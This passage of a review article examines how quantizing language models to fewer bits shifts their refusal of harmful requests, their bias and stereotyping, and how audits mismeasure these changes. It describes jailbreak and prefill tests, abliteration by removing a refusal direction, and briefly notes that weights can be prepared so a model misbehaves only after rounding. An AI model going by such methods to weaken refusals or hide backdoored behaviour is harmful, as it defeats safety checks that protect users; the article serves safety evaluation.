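The rise of 4.3 points could easily be chance, since it is only 13 more replies out of 300. If the samples are treated as independent, the change is 1.4 times its standard error, compared with 2.7 for deceptive requests and 2.1 for everyday ones. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with other random seeds or calculate confidence intervals.

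The AWQ build scored 5.7 points lower on explicit instructions, while its compliance with unsafe requests fell by 3.7 points. So two 4-bit copies of the same model can differ in which behaviour declines. Each change is small enough to be partly noise.

Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that subtle or vague tasks suffer more than explicit ones, because DeceptionBench is often morally ambiguous and the WildChat prompts are loosely worded. Their results fit the margin explanation equally well. The two tests that changed most had starting rates of 43% and 66%, and the two that changed least started at 15% and 83%. A model with a rate near the middle often has many close decisions, which rounding flips most easily. Four tests are too few to distinguish the two explanations, and under either one a safety test could be fragile or robust.

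### When a broken reply counts as a harmful one

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B appears to have lost far more safety. At INT4, its compliance with unsafe requests rose 20.9 points, from 56.7% to 77.6%. But many of its replies no longer made sense. When asked to insult the user as harshly as possible, the INT4 model produced a loop of sentences about "insinuations" that neither refused the request nor really fulfilled it.

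Agnihotri and colleagues measured this breakdown by counting repeated sequences of three words:

repetition = (number of sequences − number of different sequences) / number of sequences

A reply's repetition is the share of its three-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. For example, "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" has seven three-word sequences, and four of them repeat earlier ones, so its repetition is 4/7, or 57%. A reply counted as incoherent if its repetition exceeded 30%. The share of incoherent replies rose from 3.1% in the original model to 42% in the INT4 build.

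These percentages imply that little of the apparent rise could be coherent compliance. The judge marked 349 of the INT4 build's 450 replies as compliant, while the repetition check marked 189 as incoherent. Even if all 101 non-compliant replies were incoherent, the judge must have marked at least 88 incoherent replies as compliant.

That leaves at most 261 coherent, compliant replies, or 58.0%. The original gave 255 compliant replies, of which at most 14 were incoherent, so its coherent compliance was at least 53.6%. Coherent compliance therefore rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen by as much as 21 points. The actual danger could be somewhat greater, because a reply can give harmful advice before it starts to loop.

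The INT4 build looks less safe when only coherent replies are counted. It complied in at least 61% of them, compared with at most 58% for the original. This comparison may also be biased, because the requests that the INT4 build answered incoherently were probably not a random sample.

When a safety test counts every reply except a refusal as compliance, a model that produces gibberish appears to comply with harmful requests. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses such a test. Its keyword search would count even a page of random words as a successful jailbreak, because it counts any reply that has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases, with an exception for error messages.

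Models that still write coherently can produce a milder version of the same error. Abbas and colleagues describe it with a formula for the measured refusal rate:

measured rate = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

Here π is the true refusal rate, *s* is the share of refusals that the test detects, and *c* is the share of other replies that it correctly classifies as non-refusals. If *s* and *c* stay the same after quantization, a test that is better than chance can understate a change in π but can't show a change when there is none. If *s* or *c* changes, the measured rate can change even when π doesn't. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, and *c* is 1 in both cases. If the quantized model phrases its refusals less predictably, so that *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the measured rate falls from 54% to 48%.

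To estimate the size of this error, Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights and had two people label 100 of the replies. At 4 bits, the refusal rate measured by keyword search fell by 4.7 points. After they adjusted the results using the human labels, only 2.6 points of that drop came from a rise in harmful compliance. Another 1.0 point came from replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 points came from refusals the search missed.

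So more than half of the apparent loss was harmful. But this estimate is uncertain, because the two raters agreed only moderately and the method assumes that a reply of a given type was equally likely to be harmful at 16 and 4 bits. If that likelihood was 2.6 percentage points lower at 4 bits, the rise in harmful replies disappears.

Better scoring can avoid much of the problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives each reply that isn't a clear refusal separate scores for endorsing the harmful goal and for providing usable help. A reply that just repeats meaningless text should score low on both.

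### Ability scores can mislead too

Safety will seem to fail before ability if one test exaggerates the loss of safety and another understates the loss of ability. For example, the INT4 build of Qwen3-1.7B lost much of its ability to write programs, with its HumanEval score falling from 41.5% to 9.2%. But it lost only 5.1 points on GPQA, where the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. Comparing the GPQA result with the 20.9-point rise in unsafe compliance would wrongly suggest that safety collapsed while ability held.

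The scoring method can even determine whether a multiple-choice score rises or falls. Of the eight models Abbas and colleagues tested, SmolLM2-1.7B lost the most refusals (18.5 points by keyword search). Its accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from invented ones, rose by 9.8 points when they scored each answer by its average likelihood per token, but by only 0.8 when they used total likelihood. When the model had to choose between answers labelled A and B, accuracy fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 after averaging over both orders of the answers.

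The lettered results partly reflect a preference for one answer position. In all eight models, rounding to 4 bits significantly changed how often the model chose the first option, by up to 11.0 points. But the two methods still disagreed after averaging over every order of the options, so position explains only part of the gap. For SmolLM2, whether ability held while refusals fell depends on how ability is measured.

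Results differ just as much between safety tests. In Abbas and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of harmful requests at 16 bits and almost as many at 4 bits. But its refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous, fell by 15.2 percentage points. Qwen2.5-0.5B also barely changed on harmful requests, but its refusal rate on the harmless ones rose by 22.4 points. The obviously harmful requests were probably too easy to reveal such shifts.

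The rare 3-bit results from Lin and colleagues also depend on the kind of test. They quantized Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B with GPTQ and tested ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness:

| Average trustworthiness score | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.9% | 64.9% | 63.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.9% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 54.8% |

These scores hardly moved, whereas 3-bit GPTQ removed more than half of the benchmark performance of the similar-sized Qwen3-1.7B in Zhou and colleagues' tests. This comparison is not enough to establish whether ability or safety is lost first, although on its own it suggests that ability is lost much sooner. Lin and colleagues did not test refusals, and a model can keep its moral judgement in a questionnaire after losing its tendency to refuse.

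### More fragile or separately fragile?

The evidence fits the view that refusals and ability are separately fragile better than the view that refusals are generally more fragile. If refusals were generally more fragile, builds that lost ability but kept their refusals would be rare. The clinical Llama and the AWQ build of Qwen3-4B may be such builds, although neither result is certain. The NF4 copy of Llama-3.2-1B is another. It lost 2.8 points on HaluEval by Abbas and colleagues' main scoring method but refused nearly the same number of harmful requests as before quantization.

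Cases where a model loses safety but keeps its general ability are better documented than the reverse. Qwen2.5-7B lost medical refusals but kept its exam scores, and several of Kadadekar's builds lost refusals but still wrote well. Part of this imbalance arises because researchers are more likely to report a 4-bit model that refuses less with no visible loss of quality, which is a hazard, than one that gets worse at mathematics but keeps refusing.

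Losses of safety and general ability are not fully independent, because the same rounding error causes both. When the error is large enough, as in Qwen3-1.7B with plain INT4 rounding, the model can no longer write a coherent refusal or answer. At 4 bits with a careful method, which behaviour declines depends more on the particular model and build. In that case, it is safer to assume that a good result on either ability benchmarks or refusal tests gives almost no information about the other.

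There is too little data at 3 bits to extend this conclusion with much confidence. In Kadadekar's study, only one of the six Q3_K_S builds had its refusal rate fall by more than 10 points while its quality stayed intact, and that drop was less than 10 points when measured by the judge. No study here measured both refusals and benchmark accuracy in plain INT3 builds.

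## Do bias and stereotyping change in the same way as refusal?

Bias and stereotyping change only partly in the same way as refusal. On multiple-choice bias tests, most 8-bit models give almost the same answers as the original models, 4-bit models change somewhat in either direction, and some 3-bit models change a great deal. Many of these changes are in whether the model answers "unknown", which resembles refusing. It is much less certain whether quantized models produce more stereotypes in open-ended writing, because the result depends on the test and on who judges the replies.

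### Closed and open tests

In closed tests, a model chooses from listed answers. The best known is BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), which has 58,492 questions. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) gives the example of a man and a woman at an engineering event, where the model has to choose which of them is the engineer. If the text doesn't identify the engineer, the right answer is "unknown", and choosing the man suggests a stereotype. If the text identifies the woman as the engineer, "unknown" is wrong. A model that always answered "unknown" would never choose a stereotype, but it would fail every question where the text gives the answer.

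In open tests, the model writes something, such as advice or a short speech, and a judge decides whether it contains a stereotype. A model can pass the closed test and fail the open one, because a closed question lists the safe answer and the model only has to recognise it. *QuantiBias* adds that safety training directly rewards refusing harmful requests and picking the unbiased option, but was never aimed at stereotypes in ordinary writing. BBQ questions may also be in the training data, so a model could have learned to recognise the format.

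### Fewer "unknown" answers at 3 bits

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked whether bias grows gradually as bits are removed or appears suddenly at some threshold. They used MLX to make 8-, 6-, 4- and 3-bit copies of three chat models, quantizing the weights in groups of 64, and gave each copy 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions five times. Among the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer, they counted those on which the copy chose it at least once.

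| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity increase at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |

The change is clear at 4 bits and about three to six times as common at 3 bits. The margin formula predicts a steep rise in flips among fairly secure decisions, so no special threshold is needed to explain the increase. Perplexity was again a poor predictor, since Qwen's rose more than Mistral's but Qwen developed far fewer new stereotypes.

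The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.3, so rerunning the originals would probably also have produced a few new stereotyped answers. Rath and Maliakkal report no such rerun, so the 8-bit figures may be just sampling noise. The 3-bit changes are too consistent to be noise. The reported averages imply that on the questions that changed, the 3-bit copies chose the stereotype in about nine samples out of ten.

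But questions with no stereotyped answers at the start can only get worse. On questions where the originals nearly always chose the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. Averages over all the questions include both directions:

| Answer | BF16 | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped group | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Other group (the remainder) | 6.1% | 12.7% |

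Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantized models lose the ability to withhold judgement and fall back on stereotypes from their training data. The table fits the first claim well but not the second, because when the models stop answering "unknown", they choose the stereotyped group and the other group almost equally often, as they would if they were guessing.

This matters for BBQ's usual bias score on ambiguous questions, which simplifies to

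bias score = (stereotyped answers − answers naming the other group) / all answers

The score is 11.4% for the originals and 11.5% for the 3-bit copies. An audit that reported only this score would show almost no change, even though the copies gave over a third more stereotyped answers.

### FP8, INT8 and INT4 on the same questions

Paxton and colleagues quantized ten models, ranging from 135 million to 12 billion parameters, in five ways, including INT4 and FP8. They tested the models on both ambiguous and clear BBQ questions, using five wordings of the prompt. Average accuracy across the ten models fell by 2.2 points with INT4 weights and by 0.1 points with FP8 weights.

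Bias did not change in the same way as refusal. With INT4, biased answers rose by 3.2 points in Qwen3-1.7B and fell by 1.8 points in Qwen3-8B. Of the 50 quantized versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than their originals, but part of this apparent improvement came from answering "unknown" more often, which 20 of the 26 did even when the text contained the answer.

The largest change came from an 8-bit build. When Paxton and colleagues rounded both the weights and activations of SmolLM2-1.7B to INT8, biased answers fell by 15.1 points and accuracy fell by only 0.4. But wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16.0 points, and correct "unknown" answers rose by 11.3. Since accuracy barely changed, the build must have lost about as many correct answers on the clear questions as it gained on the ambiguous ones.

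For most builds, whether bias appeared to rise or fall depended on the wording of the prompt. Bias moved in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 builds. If each result were an independent coin toss, about three would be that consistent, so some of these effects are real.

Paxton and colleagues also removed the "unknown" option from questions that a model had answered "unknown". The model's preferences across social categories were then nearly the same before and after INT4 rounding, with correlations of 0.975 to 0.992. INT4 therefore seems to change how readily a model abstains more than which group it favours when it has to choose.

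### Stereotypes, fairness, toxicity and sentiment

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviour in four models, two of them reasoning models. Each cell below gives the result for the original model, then for its AWQ builds at 8, 4 and 3 bits.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge (MMLU), higher is better | 63.1 / 62.0 / 64.8 / 42.6 | 79.7 / 79.9 / 78.7 / 74.6 |
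| Stereotyped answers (BBQ bias score), 0 is best | 3.8 / 5.7 / 7.0 / 13.0 | 2.2 / 2.2 / 1.6 / 2.2 |
| Preference for stereotyped sentences (RedditBias), 50 is best | 73.4 / 73.3 / 72.9 / 66.7 | 74.8 / 74.3 / 75.1 / 73.3 |
| Gender gap in decisions (DT-Fairness), 0 is best | 6.1 / 0.6 / 0.4 / 9.9 | 2.0 / 7.0 / 1.0 / 8.0 |
| Toxic replies (BOLD), lower is better | 88.9 / 88.2 / 76.6 / 52.4 | 56.5 / 55.7 / 50.4 / 19.4 |
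| Positive sentiment (BOLD), higher is better | 74.3 / 73.7 / 68.8 / 66.0 | 88.4 / 88.7 / 88.6 / 87.9 |

Models tended to give more stereotyped answers with fewer bits. At 3 bits, the BBQ score rose in three of the four models. Llama's score more than tripled, but that build also lost 20 points on MMLU, so quantization had damaged it badly overall. At 4 bits, AWQ raised the score in two models and lowered it slightly in the other two.

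RedditBias compares the likelihoods that a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and its counterpart. At 3 bits, Llama's score moved towards 50, which means no preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the models had become less certain rather than less biased, because quantization lowered the likelihood of both kinds of sentence.

Unfairness also tended to rise, but the gender gap is weak evidence for this. DT-Fairness has only 200 prompts, and GPTQ raised Llama's gap to 13.8 at 8 bits but cut it to 0.2 at 4 bits. A second test gives a clearer result, though it has only 140 prompts. The model is asked which person should receive some advantage and can choose "prefer not to answer", which counts as the unbiased option. Stronger quantization made all four models choose that option less often, much as Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit models chose "unknown" less often.

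Toxicity fell sharply in most models, by 12.3 points in the 4-bit Llama and 36.5 in the 3-bit one. The prompts asked for toxic text about a social group, and the researchers removed refusals before scoring, so the drop doesn't show that the builds refused more. Shorter replies don't explain it either. Heavily quantized builds may have been less toxic partly because they follow instructions less well, as they also gave fewer useful replies. Sentiment changed much less and mostly moved from positive towards neutral.

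The 8-bit versions stayed close to the original models on most measures. The largest changes came from 3-bit AWQ and from a SmoothQuant format with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Marcuzzi and colleagues did not test FP8 and ran each test only once.

### Opposite changes behind a stable score

The strongest evidence that overall scores hide changes in individual responses still comes from *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), which found that up to 21% of responses flipped. About 2% of overall scores changed significantly with 8-bit round-to-nearest, compared with 9% for 4-bit GPTQ, 11% for AWQ, 12% for round-to-nearest and 13% for SmoothQuant. These changes were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it.

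The 21% figure comes from FMT10K, a test that uses a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge open-ended conversations. One annotator checked the classifier on three other open tests and confirmed only 64% of the changes it reported. On two of those tests, the true rate of change could be about half the reported rate. Closed tests avoid this problem, and on two of them, BBQ and a word-association test, 13–14% of answers still flipped.

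That BBQ result also depends on the scoring method. Hua and colleagues selected the option with the highest average likelihood per token instead of having the models write an answer. By this measure, the models gave almost no probability to "unknown" and were often nearly tied between the two groups. By contrast, fewer than 1% of answers flipped on a test of social stigma, where the models gave almost all the probability to answering that they couldn't tell.

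Quantization can also affect bias unevenly across social groups. In the 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points. In a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-0.5B, biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points. Hua and colleagues describe this as a 33-point spread within one model, but the two figures come from different models. The figures are also the extremes of many comparisons, so chance probably exaggerates them. Across all the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men.

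### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Emilio Ferrara's *QuantiBias* has the most detailed results on stereotypes that models introduce without being asked. It uses 320 open-ended prompts in eight languages, such as a request for help with late rent from tenants who include students and middle-aged people. The main model is Qwen3.6-27B. The two judges are Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 5, which is from outside the Qwen family.

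| Measure | 16 bits per weight | 5.24 | 2.79 | 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Ambiguous BBQ questions answered correctly | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Open answers with stereotypes, Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Open answers with stereotypes, Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Refusals and multiple-choice answers hardly changed, while the outside judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. The open-ended test had no full-precision baseline, so the results can't establish whether quantization caused any of these stereotypes. The original model might produce them just as often. Even so, the results show that refusal and BBQ scores are a poor guide to stereotypes in open-ended writing.

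The trend in stereotyping depends on which model scores it. Stereotypes nearly doubled between the 4-bit and 1-bit builds when Qwen3-8B did the scoring, but barely rose when Claude did. Ferrara therefore treats the increase as provisional.

The closest thing to a baseline is a smaller comparison of five other model families, which starts at 8 bits. Four of these families have results at both 8 and 4 bits. When Qwen3-8B scored the responses, the rate of stereotypes at 4 bits was lower in three families (8.1%, down from 9.4%, in Llama-3.1-8B, for example) and higher in Gemma-3-12B (7.5%, up from 6.6%). Between 8 and 2 bits, no family's rate changed by more than the margin of error under either judge. This comparison gives no sign that volunteered stereotypes are more common at INT4 than at 8 bits, though its samples could have missed a moderate effect.

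A second open test, CEB, gives better evidence of an increase below 3 bits. It measures how often a model continues a text in a biased way, with about 960 replies per build. Between the 4-bit build and the build at 2.79 bits per weight, the rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0% according to the outside judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% according to Qwen3-8B. The judges disagree about the size of the rise, but both found one much too large to be chance. None of these tests used plain INT3.

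The judging standard also affects how alarming the figures are. Another independent judge rated the severity of 48 answers from the 1-bit build, all of which Qwen3-8B had marked as stereotyped. It found no biased content in 10 of them and counted 33 as real stereotypes. One of the 33 is a thank-you speech that praises colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador for their dedication, creativity and team spirit. The user had asked for a paragraph highlighting their dedication and good work. Other examples are much worse, including a claim in Russian that Jews have always been inclined to accumulate wealth. A count that treats both as stereotypes is hard to interpret without human labels.

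Reasoning before answering roughly halved Qwen3.6-27B's rate of stereotyped answers, as scored by Qwen3-8B. It made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B, whose 4-bit build gave 18 stereotyped answers out of 480 with or without reasoning.

### Ferrara's policy argument

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) advises regulators that safety evaluations should state the precision of the model tested, because the developer may release a more compressed one, and should include open-ended tests in several languages. Ferrara also concludes that regulators shouldn't expect better quantization alone to solve the problem, because quantization methods select which weights to protect using text that was chosen to preserve ability and contains no signal about bias.

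The case for stating the precision is strong whether or not bias rises with compression, because flips in individual answers are enough to make a test of the original model unreliable for the quantized copy. However, Ferrara's essay wrongly claims that precision labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. In *QuantiBias*, that is roughly how much smaller the builds are than the originals, and the paper finds that labels overstate compression by 11–40%.

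The argument for open-ended testing is also sound, but it applies equally to unquantized models. Ferrara claims that compressed models reach users "measurably more biased", but the study lacks the full-precision measurement needed to support this. There is some direct support for testing in several languages. By the outside judge's scoring, the rate rose with compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but stayed flat in English and German.

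## Why does 4-bit rounding change refusal in some builds and not in others?

Whether 4-bit rounding changes refusal seems to depend more on the particular rounding errors in each build than on their total size or on how much the model has deteriorated. The best evidence so far comes mainly from Kaya's study of three small chat models, which compared real rounding errors with artificial ones of the same size.

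Three other explanations are possible. Rounding may weaken the whole model, making it worse at refusing along with everything else. Refusal may be so sensitive that any change of that size to the weights would alter it. Or rounding may erase safety training, if that training changed the weights by less than the gap between adjacent 4-bit levels.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya compared the 16-bit originals of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with copies in MLX's default 4-bit format, which rounds weights to the nearest level in groups of 64. Kaya ran two tests on each version. In the prefill test, the model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continued from there. Those tokens came from an abliterated copy of the same model, so the original and the 4-bit copy continued identical text. In the jailbreak test, the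 model received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated the whole reply itself.

| Change at 4 bits (points) | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies in the prefill test | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Compliance in the jailbreak test | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 10.3-point fall and the 6.2-point rise were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rise was in Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies in the prefill test, which went from 18.0% to 24.2%. The automated judge rated the original and the quantized copy differently on 101 requests, and the copy was the harmful one in 68 of them. The rise was 19.4 points by human labels, but the 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 33.4, and Kaya was the only labeller. It was 11.0 points by a third scorer, Llama Guard. There is therefore good evidence that harmful replies increased, but the size of the increase is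 uncertain.

Llama's compliance with jailbreaks fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so the drop in compliance doesn't mean that it became better at recognising harm. The shift disappeared when Kaya reran the jailbreak prompts with each reply already started with "Sure, here is", so on these prompts it depended on Llama generating its own opening words.

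Llama's shift first appeared on 200 trial prompts, where compliance fell by 14.5 points. The table uses 400 new prompts, which guards against chance results. For example, Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on the trial prompts but only by 3.8 on the new ones.

### The 8-bit control

Each test also included an 8-bit copy, which assigned almost the same likelihood to ordinary text as the original did. If a test shows a large shift for such a copy, the test is probably too noisy to trust.

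The 8-bit copies often worded their replies differently from the originals. In the prefill test, only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the original's word for word. The judge's verdict changed on 3.0–10.1% of prompts, but the overall rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all within the range of chance.

According to Kaya, many prefilled replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing. A tiny error changes an early token and therefore the rest of the reply, which can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. One newly answered request is therefore weak evidence of lost safety, and the net change across requests matters more.

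### Is the model just weaker?

In Kaya's results, the builds that lost the most ability did not show the largest shifts in refusal, which suggests that lost refusals are not a symptom of general weakening. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B lost 0.265 nats per token, nearly twice as much as the default 4-bit copy, but its rate of harmful replies in the prefill test fell by only 0.7 points. Llama lost the least likelihood of the three models and had the largest shift.

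Kaya ran no benchmarks, so a test of reasoning or knowledge might have ranked the builds better than likelihood did. But Kadadekar found builds that refused less with no loss of writing quality, which is also evidence against general weakening. General weakening is still the best explanation for models so damaged that they write gibberish.

### Artificial errors of the same size

To test whether any disturbance of that size would have done the same, Kaya made artificial versions of the rounding error. Let W be a matrix of original weights and E its rounding error, so that the 4-bit copy is W + E. The artificial versions were ordinary 16-bit models with one of these changes:

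- The reversed error, W − E, moves every weight by the same amount as rounding does, but in the opposite direction.
- The shuffled errors keep the values of E within each group of 64 weights but put them in a random order.
- The Gaussian errors replace E with bell-curve noise that has the same total size in each row of the matrix.
- The scaled errors, W + ½E and W + 2E, keep the pattern but halve or double it.

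Kaya also built W + E as a 16-bit model, which reproduced both shifts (+4.8 points for Qwen and −10.7 for Llama). The shifts therefore come from the errors in the weights, not from the software that runs 4-bit models.

The table shows Qwen2.5-3B on the prefill test and Llama-3.2-3B on the jailbreak test. The loss is in nats per token.

| Error added | Qwen, loss | Qwen, change in harmful replies | Llama, loss | Llama, change in compliance |
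|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled (3 versions) | 0.155 to 0.180 | −1.8 to +2.7 | 0.066 to 0.069 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
| Gaussian (3 versions) | 0.138 to 0.178 | −2.5 to +2.0 | 0.061 to 0.067 | +0.3 to +6.5 |
| Reversed | 0.131 | −3.0 | 0.061 | +3.7 |
| Half size | 0.033 | +2.7 | 0.005 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0.855 | +10.7 | 0.224 | −17.8 |

The six random errors raised Qwen's rate by an average of 0.4 points and lowered Llama's by 1.1, and chance could explain both averages. If Qwen became more harmful under any disturbance, the random errors should have pushed it the same way as the real one. The reversed error gave an estimate of the opposite sign in both models. Neither estimate is statistically significant by itself, but each clearly differs from the result for the real error.

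Individual random errors can change refusal even though their average effect is near zero. One Gaussian error raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points and one shuffled error lowered it by 7.3, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Kaya calls the shifts in the real Llama and Qwen copies "rounding-specific", but the Llama results don't establish that rounding errors affect refusal more than other errors of the same size. Llama's six random errors gave results with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real copy is less than two standard deviations from their average, so it could be just an unusually strong case of what any error of that size can do. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, where the real copy is almost three standard deviations from the average. Both estimates are rough because each rests on six random errors.

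The three shuffled errors lowered Llama's compliance by an average of 4.8 points, about half as much as the real error did. Part of Llama's shift may therefore depend on the size of the errors in each group of weights rather than on which weight has which error.

Ordinary accuracy also depends on more than the size of the error. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared 4-bit rounding with random noise of the same power in two small models on multiple-choice questions. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, rounding did much less damage than noise. The rounded version scored 79.9% on one test, while two noisy versions each scored about 68%. In the 0.6-billion-weight model, the rounded version scored between the two noisy ones, which got 38.6% and 33.4%. None of the weight statistics the study tried distinguished rounding from noise.

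### Why refusals can shift when likelihood doesn't

The half-size error gave the most worrying result for anyone who checks a build by its perplexity. It raised Llama's loss by only 0.005 nats per token, which Kaya thinks a perplexity test would probably miss, but it lowered compliance by 5.8 points.

The mathematics of small errors suggests why. Let *m* be the margin by which refusing leads complying on some request, and let *a* be the factor that scales the error. For small errors,

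m(W + aE) ≈ m(W) + a × (g · E)

where *g* lists how sensitive the margin is to each weight, and g · E multiplies each sensitivity by the matching error and adds up the results. Reversing the error reverses the change in the margin, and halving the error halves it. With a random error, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. A real build has one fixed error and so one fixed sum for each request. The overall refusal rate shifts if these sums mostly have the same sign across many requests.

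Likelihood behaves differently because the original model is close to the best possible predictor of its own replies. The loss is nearly flat there and grows with the square of the error. Half the error should therefore cause a quarter of the loss but half of the shift in refusals. It caused 23% of the loss and 44% of the shift in Qwen, and 13% of the loss and 56% of the shift in Llama. The formula is only approximate, since Llama's reversed error changed compliance by much less than the real one did.

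The effect depends on the particular rounding error, so someone who controls the weights can also prepare a model that misbehaves only after rounding. Studies cited by Kaya have demonstrated this.

### Other 4-bit methods

AWQ, GPTQ, MXFP4 and Q4_K_M all produce different errors from the same original weights. Kaya ran them on the two tests that had shown a shift:

| 4-bit build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
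|---|---|---|---|
| Default (round-to-nearest) | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen but not the one in Llama, while MXFP4 reproduced the one in Llama but not the one in Qwen. Q4_K_M shifted neither model overall. It changed 15.8% of the verdicts on Qwen and 11.5% of those on Llama, but the changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Its extra bits don't explain the lack of a shift, because an MLX build of Qwen with groups of 32 weights also uses 5.00 bits per weight and still raised harmful replies by 4.1 points.

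Comparing the errors themselves doesn't predict the shifts either. Kaya measured how closely each method's error resembled the default one, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no resemblance. In Llama, GPTQ scored 0.32 and MXFP4 only 0.07, yet MXFP4 lowered compliance by three times as much. This is consistent with the formula above, because two errors with little in common can still have similar effects on the margin. As a result, nobody can yet tell from a 4-bit file which way its refusals have moved.

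These results come from three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, which each gave one reply per prompt at temperature 0, with at most 128 tokens per reply. The artificial errors were tried on only two combinations of model and test. They are good evidence that size and likelihood don't determine the shift in those two cases, but they can't show how common such shifts are in larger models.

### How audits of the same model can disagree

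Two audits of "Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits" may have tested different files. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rates of the AWQ and GPTQ copies fell by more than 20 points. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy did not clearly change and the GPTQ copy complied less often. Different rounding errors could explain several points of this gap but probably not all of it, judging by how much Llama's results varied between the random errors. The audits also used different prompts and scoring, and Kadadekar's seems to have run the original and quantized models in different programs.

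Audits of the same file can reach different conclusions if they use different tests. For example, the default 4-bit Llama's results shifted on the jailbreak test but not on the prefill test.

Chance can make results differ more than auditors may expect. In the prefill test, about 18% of the judge's verdicts for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama changed at 4 bits. If verdicts flip at random in both directions, the net shift has a standard error of √(0.18/n), where *n* is the number of prompts. That is 1.8 percentage points with 562 prompts and 4.2 with 100, so in a 100-prompt test, a build with no real change could appear to gain or lose 8 points.

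### Weakly held refusals

In *A first-order theory of decision flips under post-training quantization*, Razan and Shivam (2026) studied which requests a model stops refusing after quantization. They compared real 4-bit errors with random noise in the weights and measured the margin of the first token in each reply. According to Kaya, the noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that were lost were those that had the smallest margins in the original model.

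Shewale and colleagues also found that using noise to predict flips could underestimate them when a chat model has to choose between two replies. Real rounding error therefore seems to affect these decisions in a way that evenly spread noise doesn't. However, the first token is an imperfect guide to the whole reply, since a model can begin with an apology and then comply.

Kaya's prefill results also suggest that 4-bit rounding breaks weak refusals more easily. With no forced tokens, rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies from 1.6% to 4.3%. With two forced tokens, which make refusing harder, the rate rose from 10.9% to 17.6%.

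Margins show which decisions are easy to flip, but the particular error determines whether it pushes the model towards complying or towards refusing.

### What changes inside the model

Refusal in many chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the activations. Researchers can find it by averaging the activations on harmful prompts and subtracting the average on harmless ones. People make abliterated models by removing this direction. 4-bit rounding may damage it in the builds where refusal changes.

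Most of the evidence suggests that rounding barely changes the refusal direction. Kadadekar compared this direction in 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds with that in their original models. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that lost most of their refusals. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found similarities above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds.

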